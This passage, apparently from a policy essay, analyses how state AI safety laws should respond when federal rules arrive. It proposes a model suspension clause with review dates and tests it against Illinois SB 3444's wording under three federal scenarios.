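Officials can act too quickly as well as too slowly. Georgia's banking commissioner took six days to release the state's banks, and made the release retroactive. To guard against weak claims of conflict, Buzbee proposed a review committee of federal officials and state representatives that would take evidence and rule before any court did. Creating the committee would require an act of Congress, but a state could make its own official produce the same kind of written record.

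The choice between a permanent end and a suspension is easier, and it favors suspension. Both times that state rules came back fully, the state had kept its text, and the drug law shows how quickly an agency may remove text it thinks it no longer needs. A suspension barely burdens the state while federal law is working. The main drawback is that the text may be out of date when it takes effect again. An AI law written in 2026 and suspended until 2030 could come back with a compute threshold that misses many dangerous models, so the state should keep revising the law while it is suspended.

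### A review date that does not depend on Congress

A state can also set a date for reconsidering its law whether or not Congress has acted. Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. When a legislature is likely to have made mistakes at first, as with AI, a second decision lets it use what it has learned.

The record of such reviews is mixed. Gersen reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-paid legal services lapse. From 1976 onwards, about half the states passed laws that required periodic reviews of agencies, but these laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews were costly and the benefits uncertain. Kysar (2011) disagrees with Gersen, finding that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers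 better information or more flexibility.

Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study that may explain some of the disagreement. In the study, sunset laws worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The study was about whether reviewing agencies and regulations brought economic gains, so it provides little direct evidence about safety rules.

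The threat of expiry makes legislators pay attention to an AI safety law, but if they then fail to agree, the state loses its protections because of its own clause. Requiring a hearing and a recorded vote while the law stays in force would be safer, but it would put less pressure on the legislature, and some reviews would probably be perfunctory.

### A model clause and three tests

A clause that follows these choices could read:

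> (a) A developer need not perform a duty under this Act while a matching federal duty that is at least as strict is in force and binds that developer.
>
> (b) A federal duty is at least as strict if it covers everything the state duty covers, allows no more time, and carries a penalty.
>
> (c) The exemption begins once the Attorney General publishes a finding that names both duties and the date of the federal text. The Attorney General shall answer a developer's request within 90 days, with reasons. A court may review the answer.
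>
> (d) If the federal duty ends or stops binding the developer, the exemption ends the same day. If the federal text or its official interpretation changes, the exemption ends after 90 days unless the Attorney General renews the finding.
>
> (e) All other duties remain in force.
>
> (f) By January 1, 2029, and every two years after that, the legislature shall hold a hearing and a recorded vote on whether to amend this Act. The Act stays in force unless the legislature amends or repeals it.

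To compare this with the wording of Illinois SB 3444, suppose a state act requires developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo a yearly audit and protect whistleblowers. In every test, the federal government acts on March 1, 2027, companies must comply from March 1, 2028, and federal law doesn't bar stricter state rules. The comparison uses the most likely reading of SB 3444, that it ends permanently when the federal government acts.

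| Federal event | Result under SB 3444's wording | Result under the model clause |
|---|---|---|
| A weak rule that requires only incident reports, within 30 days | The whole act ends in March 2027. Nobody has to report incidents for a year, and then reports can take 30 days. The other three duties have no replacement. | Nothing ends. From March 2028 developers report to both governments. |
| A strong minimum standard with frameworks, 48-hour incident reports and yearly audits | The whole act ends in March 2027. None of the four duties applies for a year, and whistleblower protection has no replacement. | The state duties apply until March 2028, when federal ones replace three of them. Whistleblower protection stays. |
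| The same strong standard, which Congress repeals on March 1, 2030, two years after its duties began | No duties apply after the repeal unless the legislature votes again. | The three suspended duties return on March 1, 2030. |

SB 3444's wording does worst on the second test, because the state loses its law even though Congress has allowed states to go further.

The model clause has weak points too. In the second test, a developer that asks for a finding too late could have to comply with both sets of rules for up to 90 days. It could avoid this by asking early, since the federal text would be public a year before it becomes binding. If an agency weakened the federal standard, developers could follow the weaker version for up to 90 days. In the third test, a company might have to restart its state reports overnight after a repeal, though repeals usually come with some warning. A legislature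 could add a short grace period for audits and frameworks, but a grace period for incident reports would bring back a gap in reporting.

The equivalence clauses of California, New York and Illinois are better than the model clause in one respect, because they let the state penalise a developer that breaks the federal standard. The model clause leaves that to federal officials. Under the model clause, if a federal agency stopped enforcing a duty that was still law, the state could do nothing until the attorney general declined to renew a finding, which paragraph (d) allows only when the text or its interpretation changes. A legislature worried about this should use an equivalence clause or make failure to enforce a ground for ending the exemption.

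### Objections to a conditional clause

Industry would object that the conditions bring back the conflicting rules the clause was supposed to remove, and in the first test they do. Developers would file two reports about the same incident, perhaps using different definitions. This duplication is tolerable for reports, because the alternative is a year without any, followed by reports that arrive a month late. Duplicate audits would cost much more. If the federal audit were nearly as good as the state's, the state should consider amending its own rule to match, and it could do so at the vote held every two years.

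Officials might also never find a federal rule good enough. An attorney general seeking higher office might gain little from releasing AI companies from a popular law. In California and New York, an agency can already decline to designate a federal standard that qualifies. The model clause's deadline, written reasons, court review and short list of things to compare are meant to prevent unjustified refusals, but they would be imperfect because courts often defer to officials on technical questions. It still makes sense for the state duty to continue while the question is open, because wrongly holding companies to two sets of duties is less harmful than wrongly releasing them and leaving no duty in place to protect the public.

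Firms also need to know which rules will apply in a few years. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, acknowledges that a single federal choice lets manufacturers plan without worrying about what a series of uncoordinated regulators might do. But Buzbee argues that a single decision-maker can also get the rule wrong or let it go out of date, and a federal maximum prevents anyone else from correcting it. A federal minimum lets states act when that happens.

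The spam law supports Buzbee's argument on this point, and federal health privacy law shows that a minimum can work for decades, at some cost to companies that operate in many states. The argument for a minimum is stronger for AI, because the models change faster than either industry did. It is weaker where a state rule would force changes to a product sold nationwide, but the current state acts seldom require such changes because most of their duties concern documents and reports.

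SB 3444's clause would not have given companies much certainty, since they might have learned only in a lawsuit whether the act had ended. A published finding gives them a date when the state rules end, but no guarantee that the rules will never return. Companies that value such a guarantee will still prefer a permanent end.

The hardest objection to answer is that no state wording binds Congress. If a federal act expressly bars state rules from the day the president signs it, as the drug-tracing act did, the model clause cannot keep the barred duties in force. It can only preserve duties outside the federal bar and restore the others if Congress lifts the bar.

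State drafting may have some influence before that point. Morrison Foerster suggests that clauses that already accept good federal standards could inform the debate in Congress over whether an express bar is necessary. A company that can satisfy a state by obeying federal law has less reason to demand such a bar, but companies that want weaker rules, rather than simpler ones, would still want one.

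When a federal bar on state rules creates a gap, federal law has to close it. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty binds the same firm, which is how agencies read the credit reporting law in 2003. It could also tell an agency to issue temporary rules first. Gersen notes that agencies sometimes put temporary regulations into force immediately while the permanent version goes through public comment. A temporary rule for AI incident reports could simply give firms an address to write to and a 72-hour deadline.
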